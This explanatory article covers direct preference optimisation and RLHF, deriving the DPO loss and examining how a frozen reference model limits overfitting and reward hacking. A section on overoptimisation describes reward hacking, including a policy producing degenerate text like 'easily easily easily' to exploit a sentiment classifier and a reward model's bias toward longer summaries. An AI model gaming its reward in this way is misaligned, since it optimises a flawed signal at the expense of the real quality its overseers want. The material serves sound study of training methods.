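# Direct preference optimisation and the role of the frozen reference model

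## How are language models trained on human preferences?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the first ChatGPT. Both methods compare the model being trained with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from which training started. The usual argument for the reference model is that it stops the trained model from drifting into bad responses that fit the training signal. Assessing this argument requires an understanding of RLHF, because DPO takes its objective from RLHF.

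RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it after an imitation stage and alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that people recognise easily but can't write down as a rule.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate a response, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

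π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

Such products shrink quickly, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A response of a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-probability of about −69 nats, so long responses have very low log-probabilities even when every word is unsurprising.

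In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert explains that RLHF simplifies this setup by treating the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action, with a single reward at the end. The policy, π, is therefore the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over whole responses.

A model trained only on web text is a poor starting point because it continues a prompt instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses, so the loss for a prompt x with response y is −log π(y | x). *Training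 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

SFT has a weakness that more examples don't remove. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that maximising likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, add that good demonstrations typically cost more to obtain than comparisons.

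### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a labeller preferred. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

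In the standard recipe, both responses come from the SFT model and a labeller picks the better one, but some projects do this differently. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, mixed summaries from the current policy, the SFT model and the people who wrote the posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so a labeller had to read a prompt only once to produce 6 to 36 pairs. Comparisons are meant to avoid two problems that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found when they tried numerical marks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*: good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

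The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, as did the researchers on the Reddit project when they labelled the same pairs. Some of the noise isn't random. In the 2019 work, the trained summarising policy copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, a habit that the later stages of training can't distinguish from a real preference.

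To turn comparisons into a score, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward r, a single number, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

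The reward model is a separate network that estimates r. Developers usually take the SFT model, put a small layer on top that outputs one number, and train it on the preference pairs. If y_w is the preferred response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser), the loss on a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The reward model's loss on each pair is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so pushing the scores further apart still lowers it on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

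A reward model can predict human preferences well and still have exploitable flaws. Stiennon and colleagues' larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers on news summaries almost as often as labellers agreed with one another, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

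### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to adjust the policy until its responses score as highly as possible. RLHF does this with a restraint attached:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x from a dataset and responses y that the policy generates, so the responses being scored change as the policy changes. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is usually the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

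KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Take any response and divide the policy's probability for it by the reference's; the logarithm of that fraction is the log-ratio. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose only two responses exist, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The log-ratio of A is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and the log-ratio of B is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The divergence is the average of these log-ratios under the policy, 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61), or about 0.37 nats. A log-ratio can be negative, as B's is here, but the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

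The measure is asymmetric because it weights each response by the policy's own probability of giving it. A response that the policy often gives but the reference almost never would adds a lot to the sum, while one that the policy has dropped altogether adds nothing. Swapping the two distributions in the example changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51.

If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, we can compare four policies under a strong and a weak penalty.

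| Policy's probability for A | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective with β = 1 | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With β = 1, the best of the four policies modestly favours A, while with β = 0.1 the best one gives A every time. The reward model is the same in both columns, so β alone determines how strongly it influences the best policy.

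Real training runs move the model much further from the reference model than this toy example does. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful 24-token continuations of stories, they aimed for a divergence of 10 nats. That is about 0.4 nats per token, which makes a typical token about one and a half times as likely as before. Over a whole continuation, this compounds to a factor of about 22,000.

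Developers cannot sum over all possible responses, so they approximate the objective by sampling, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still calls the most commonly used algorithm with learned reward models. In each step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each complete response. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), that score is assigned to the last token, while every token receives a small KL penalty computed from the reference model's probability for it. Another network, called the value model or critic, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips each update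 to limit how far the policy moves from its recent version, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its fixed starting point. The cycle then repeats with new responses, typically for hundreds of steps according to *OPPO* (2025). This process keeps four models in memory: the policy and the critic, which are being trained, and the reward model and the reference, which are frozen. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a model in training takes 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2, so four models of 7 billion parameters each need about 250 gigabytes before any working memory, of which the frozen reference takes only 14.

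### Overfitting and reward hacking

Training on human preferences can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. Overfitting means fitting chance patterns in the training labels so closely that performance on new cases suffers. Reward hacking, also known as overoptimisation, means scoring higher on a learned measure of quality while true quality stalls or falls.

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when OpenAI first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. A response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times in that pass. OpenAI then processed all the pairs from each prompt together, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a great deal. The overfitting came from training the reward model on a finite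 set of labels, with no policy involved, and held-out labels were enough to detect it.

An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues illustrates reward hacking. The policy's task was to continue passages from novels, and its reward came from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued one passage about a woman's love for a man with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and a second sample for the same passage contained the same string of words. The classifier may have been good at judging reviews, but it had not been trained on text like this, and its scores were no longer meaningful. Testing it on held-out reviews would not have revealed the problem, which arises only once a policy is optimised for high scores.

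Overfitting can make over-optimisation worse, since an overfitted reward model has more errors for the policy to exploit. The literature doesn't always separate the two terms. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, say that a policy "overfits" when it has been optimised too far against its reward model. The distinction matters for DPO, which fits a policy directly to a fixed set of labels and so might suffer from either problem.

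In early RLHF work, Ziegler and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid, to keep its output varied, and, in the storytelling tasks, to preserve coherence, which the labellers weren't asked to judge. Stiennon and colleagues gave the first two reasons as well, and found that people liked the summaries less when the policy was optimised too hard against the reward model.

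## How does DPO do without a separate reward model?

RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then uses PPO to search for the policy that best balances reward against divergence from the reference model. DPO skips both steps by using an explicit formula for this optimal policy, which PPO can only approximate. Solving the formula for the reward gives the reward for which a given policy is optimal, so the loss that trains a reward model can train the policy instead. The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this idea.

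To illustrate the whole derivation, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The reference model therefore gives the worst response most often.

### The best policy as a formula

For any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

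where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all possible responses y.

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The products don't add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their sum, the partition function Z(x), to turn them back into probabilities.

With β = 1, the factors for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing by this sum gives an optimum of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 5, the factors are only 1, 1.22 and 1.49, and the optimum is about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, which is much closer to the reference.

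To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the RLHF objective for an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising the policy's divergence from π*. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so π* maximises the objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this the same way and requires only that Z(x) be finite, which is true whenever rewards have an upper limit.

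We can check this in the example with β = 1. The highest possible value of the objective is log 2.79, or 1.03. The reference scores 0.70, which is its expected reward, because its penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so it scores 0.39.

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues also connect it to theories of human choice in which a person maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default.

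### Why Z(x) is out of reach

Training is still necessary even with a reward model and this formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 model at 128,000 tokens. That allows more than 10^510 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and computing Z(x) would require the reward of each one.

Estimating Z(x) by sampling is impractical. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so a developer could in principle score a sample of responses and average exp(r/β) over them. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that if rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a reasonably precise estimate at β = 0.1 would need about 10^40 samples. A response one standard deviation above the mean counts about 22,000 times as much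 as an average one, and nearly all of the total comes from responses around ten standard deviations above the mean, which are too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size.

Matrenok and colleagues avoid this by replacing each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. This new reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z(x) equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Their method can learn from single scored responses, but it needs a source of scores and a set of reference responses to every prompt. DPO keeps the original reward and learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, in which Z(x) cancels.

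### From the policy back to the reward

The rearranged formula above gives the reward as β times a log-ratio, plus β log Z(x). The table shows the log-ratios in the example.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Log-ratio, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 5 | Log-ratio, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0.429 | −0.153 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 0.315 | 0.047 |
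| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 0.256 | 0.247 |

We can recover the differences between rewards from the probabilities alone, but we need Z(x) to recover the rewards themselves. At β = 1, the log-ratios of C and B differ by 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1, which is the difference between their rewards. At β = 5, they differ by 0.2, and multiplying by β gives 1 again.

Differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Substituting the expression for the reward into it gives

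P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] + β log Z(x) − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] − β log Z(x))

and the two Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

For C against B, this is σ(1), or about 0.73, which matches the probability given by the true rewards. Z(x) cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt, because its value depends on the prompt. Preference pairs always meet this condition.

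The same step works for longer rankings, like those InstructGPT's labellers produced. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) cancels at each choice. In the example, the ranking C, B, A has a probability of about 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, whether we calculate it from the rewards or the log-ratios.

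### The loss

So far, π* has been the optimum for a known reward. In practice nobody knows the reward, and developers have only the labelled pairs. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts it to make the labels as probable as possible. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

and the full loss is its average over the dataset. This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with a different score inside. The reward model computes its score with a separate network, whereas DPO uses β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the implicit reward. If we call the difference between the two log-ratios the margin, the loss is simply −log σ(β × margin).

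Training usually starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that every implicit reward is then zero, because every log-ratio is log 1 = 0. The margin is zero too, so the loss on every pair starts at −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.69. If a run starts at a different value, something is usually wrong with the set-up.

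With enough noisy labels, the loss is lowest at the true reward difference. Suppose many people compare B and C, and 73% of them prefer C, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. With β = 1, the average loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, falls to 0.58 at a margin of 1, and rises again to 0.86 at a margin of 3, because the 27% of labels that favour B add a large loss when the policy is overconfident. If the dataset contains only one label for the pair, there is no opposing label to add this loss, so a wider margin always lowers the total.

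It also helps to regroup the four probabilities in the loss. The margin equals

log [π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

which is the policy's log-odds for the preferred response minus the reference's. In the example, the reference's odds of C against B are 0.2 to 0.3, or 0.67. At the optimum for β = 1, they are 1.81, which is higher by a factor of e. DPO therefore measures how far the policy has shifted the odds, regardless of where they started.

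According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this correction is essential because a loss without it could favour responses that were already likely. In the example, without the reference terms and with β = 1, a label preferring A to B would start with a loss of 0.47 and one preferring C to B would start at 0.92, just because the model already gives A often and C rarely. With the reference terms, both start at 0.69. This explains what the reference does in this loss, but doesn't prove that every good preference loss needs one.

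The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term in the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as implicit in the use of the reference model, which is true in the sense that the loss is derived from an objective containing the penalty. But the loss uses only the two responses in each pair, while the KL divergence is an average over everything the policy might generate. Measuring that average during training requires sampling from the policy separately.

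### The gradient

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Two steps lead to it. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), which produces the middle factor. The derivative of u, the difference in implicit rewards, produces β and the bracket. (Anyone checking this against the original paper should use the main text, because the appendix has the two log-ratios the wrong way round.)

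The bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the Bradley–Terry probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training. It is 0.27 when the preferred response leads by an implicit reward of 1, 0.05 when it leads by 3, and 0.73 when it trails by 1. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues credit this weighting with keeping the model from degenerating.

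β appears both in front of the gradient and inside the weight, with opposite effects. A small β makes the first steps smaller, but it also lets the policy travel much further before the weight fades. For the weight to fall to 0.05, the margin must reach about 3 nats at β = 1 and about 30 nats at β = 0.1. A shift of 30 nats multiplies the odds by roughly 10^13. This is how β controls the strength of the hold on the policy even though the loss has no explicit penalty.

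In *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert works through the same derivative and notes that the reference's log-probabilities drop out of the bracket because the reference is frozen. For a single pair, the reference therefore affects the size of the update, through the weight, but not its direction.

The weight also explains why the policy settles at the true reward difference when labels are noisy and plentiful. At the optimum for B and C, the 73% of labels that favour C each have a weight of 0.27, and the 27% that favour B each have a weight of 0.73, so their opposing effects on the policy cancel.

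### One training step

In code, the method is short. The steps below follow the version that Rafailov and colleagues published with their paper.

```
take a batch of preference pairs (x, y_w, y_l)

for each pair:
    ratio_w = log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)
    ratio_l = log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)
    margin  = ratio_w − ratio_l
    loss    = −log σ(β × margin)

average the losses over the batch
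compute the gradient for the parameters of π only
update π and leave π_ref unchanged
```

By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, β = 0.1 and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. During training, the policy generates no text and only computes the probabilities of responses already in the dataset.

Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the implicit reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios. *From r to Q* (2024) derives the same loss by treating each token as a separate action, whereas the original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action. In the token-level version, the expected value of starting from the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels, as Z(x) does in the original.

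Because the dataset and the reference model never change, developers can compute the reference's log-probabilities once, store them, and remove the reference from memory before training. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half, but the saving depends on the set-up. If the model in training takes 16 bytes per parameter and the frozen one takes 2, removing the frozen weights saves only about a ninth of their combined memory.

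In this example of a single step, the three-response policy has one adjustable score per response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The step uses one pair, in which the labeller preferred C to B, with β = 1 and a step size of 1. The weight is 0.5, so C's score rises by 0.5 and B's falls by the same amount. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. The margin is now 1, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

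This one step happens to produce the correct reward difference between B and C, but the policy is still far from the optimum of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. It gives A nearly half the probability because A has not been in any of the labelled comparisons. Recovering the full optimum requires comparisons that link all the responses.

The loss also leaves the absolute probabilities of the two responses in a pair undetermined. It falls when the preferred response becomes more likely, but also when both become less likely and the rejected one drops faster. According to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library, the margin between the two typically grows because the rejected response becomes less likely, not because the preferred one becomes more likely.

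### Does the implicit reward leave anything out?

A separate reward model can output any number for any response, but DPO's implicit reward has to equal β times a log-ratio between two probability distributions. This looks like a restriction, because the policy can't make one response more likely without making others less likely. Some human preferences might therefore be impossible to express in this form.

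Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent every reward function, up to equivalence. They call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for π* by the same factor.

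Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The proof constructs this reward by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the same class, and by the rearranged formula it equals β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

For the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1, subtracting 1.03 gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the log-ratios in the table. With β = 5, subtracting 0.76 gives implicit rewards of −0.76, 0.24 and 1.24. The differences between responses are the same in both cases.

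Each class contains only one reward of this form. Suppose there were two, belonging to policies π and π′. They would differ by some amount f(x), so π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities must add up to 1, so f(x) must be zero. DPO therefore fixes the arbitrary constant that an ordinary reward model leaves open, and it can still represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences.

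### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the choices of a mixed group of labellers may not. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently, as R–P–Q, Q–R–P and P–Q–R from best to worst. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because P would need a higher reward than Q, Q than R, and R than P. A separate reward model based on Bradley–Terry has the same problem, so this is no reason to choose RLHF over DPO.

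The policy must also be able to express the optimum. The proof that π* is best and Theorem 1 both assume the policy can be any distribution, as though the model had a separate parameter for every response to every prompt. Gopalan and colleagues stress that real language models have far fewer parameters than that. If some setting of the parameters gives an implicit reward that matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds the same policy as RLHF given enough data. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest fit it can, which depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

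The reference must give every response a probability above zero. If it gave C a probability of zero, C's log-ratio would be undefined, and the optimal policy would never produce C, however high its reward. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every token a nonzero probability. In practice, a response that is very unlikely under the reference can remain unlikely despite a higher reward. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 raises the log-odds by 10 nats, so a response that starts 100 nats behind is still 90 nats behind.

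Finally, the loss needs to have a minimum. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO and RLHF lead to the same optimal policy if some reward minimises the reward model's loss on the data. If every labeller prefers C to B, no such reward exists, because widening the gap between their rewards always lowers the loss. Large preference datasets often have just one label per pair, so this case is common.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to make the preferred response the more likely one. The example fails this condition at β = 5. C has the higher reward, but the optimum gives it a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for B, because the reference model gives B a higher probability than C and the reward difference, divided by five, is too small to offset this. Yang and colleagues conclude that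 DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when the condition fails.

The algebra doesn't support a conclusion that strong. At β = 5, the log-ratios of B and C still differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry probability is still 0.73, and with enough labels the DPO loss has its minimum at the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would also favour the worse response here. Their condition is better read as a warning that, under the objective both methods share, even the best policy can keep the reference's mistakes when the reference is poor and β is large.

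They also raise a practical problem specific to DPO's gradient. The weight on a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, so training may slow down before the preferred response has overtaken the rejected one. For a pair in which C is preferred to B, the weight at β = 5 falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.49 at that point, so for this pair the slowdown matters only when β is large.

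## Why should a frozen reference model guard against overfitting and reward hacking?

DPO inherits its reference model from RLHF, and researchers developed most of the arguments for keeping one with RLHF in mind. They argue that learned rewards are accurate only near the labelled responses, that the starting model has abilities worth preserving, that comparison with a reference makes training updates smaller on pairs the policy has already learned, and that an optimal policy can't move far from the reference. Each argument depends on a condition that may not hold in practice.

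### Staying where the reward is accurate

A reward model learns from responses that labellers have compared. In the standard recipe, the SFT model generates these responses, so the reward model's training data contains little text unlike the SFT model's. Rafailov and colleagues therefore describe the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still calls the penalty the most common solution when the reward model is trained on samples from an initial policy, but adds that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

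The same reasoning applies to DPO, whose implicit reward also comes from a finite set of comparisons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, training can push both reward models and direct preference losses beyond what the data covers, which can lead to reward hacking.

The optimal policy favours responses that are likely under the reference, but a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh this. Suppose the reference makes a sensible answer a million times as likely as a particular piece of gibberish, and the learned reward wrongly scores the gibberish higher. By the formula for the optimal policy, the gibberish needs a lead of 13.8 in reward to become as likely as the sensible answer at β = 1, but only 1.4 at β = 0.1.

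To guard against overfitting and reward hacking, the reference model must resemble whatever produced the labelled responses, which isn't always possible. Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model, so they made a substitute reference by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses. This brings the reference closer to the unknown model, but the substitute wasn't trained on the rejected responses, which make up half of what the labellers saw.

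*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that no choice of β solves the problem if the reference and the reward are both poor. A strong penalty holds the policy near a bad reference, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward's mistakes.

### The reference as a prior

The reference model would be useful even if the reward were perfect. Without a penalty for diverging from it, the policy with the highest expected reward gives the single best response every time, or divides its probability among responses that tie for best. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and cite earlier observations of the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Better exploration or a more accurate reward wouldn't prevent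 the collapse, because the collapsed policy is the one that maximises expected reward.

Their remedy is to read the KL-regularised objective as Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution and updates it with evidence. The formula for π* already has this shape:

- the prior is the reference, π_ref(y | x)
- the evidence is exp(r(x, y)/β)
- the posterior is π*(y | x), after division by Z(x)

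Maximising the RLHF objective means minimising the policy's KL divergence from π*. This is variational inference, which approximates a posterior, here π*, with the closest distribution that is practical to compute with. Korbak and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a dialogue system that must never swear. The evidence is 0 for a response that contains a curse and 1 for any other. The posterior excludes every response with a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of the others, so the system should stay as fluent as before.

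*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if several answers share the same reward, a KL-regularised policy that has converged gives them in the same proportions as the starting model did. Two correct answers with starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 stay at a ratio of three to one, whatever the value of β. This preserves only the variety the starting model already had, so if that model nearly always gives one of the correct answers, the trained policy will keep favouring it.

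Exact ties are rare, though, and β matters a lot for near ties. If one answer has a reward of 1.0 and another 0.9, the optimum at β = 0.1 shifts the odds towards the first by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 22,000, and the second answer nearly disappears. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL term as a force that opposes the pressure to collapse but needs careful tuning to prevent it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little help with this tuning.

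How much a prior helps also depends on the quality of the model that supplies it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that KL regularisation preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but reduces training accuracy somewhat. With a weak base model, the penalty can hold back learning, which may be why studies of it seem to contradict one another.

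### Does staying close preserve knowledge?

The prior contains the model's general knowledge as well as its style. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether distance from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, and then checked its scores on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on the KL divergence from the starting model accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. (They averaged over the starting model's responses, the reverse of the RLHF penalty, and used prompts from the new task.)

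In a smaller experiment, a network learned to sort digits into odd and even, and its forgetting was measured on pictures of clothing. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. When SFT used correct labels constructed to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation because the distance changed while the training method stayed the same.

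This supports staying close, but it isn't evidence for using a KL penalty to do so. Their reinforcement learning runs had no penalty and stayed close because each update reweighted responses that the model had just produced. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the low forgetting of reinforcement learning to fresh samples rather than the KL term, and reports that SFT on responses from the initial model alone didn't match it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't get this benefit automatically.

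The choice of prompts also affects how well a reference model prevents forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting, and the usual KL penalty made new tasks harder to learn without reducing it. They attribute this to the penalty measuring divergence on the current prompts, which can stand in for earlier ones only if the two sets are similar. If they are right, comparing a policy with its reference on chat prompts does little to protect skills that chat prompts never exercise.

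### A gradient weight that fades

DPO has a further safeguard in its gradient. As the policy learns a pair, the weight on that pair, σ(−β × margin), falls.

| Margin (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.007 | about 10^−11 |

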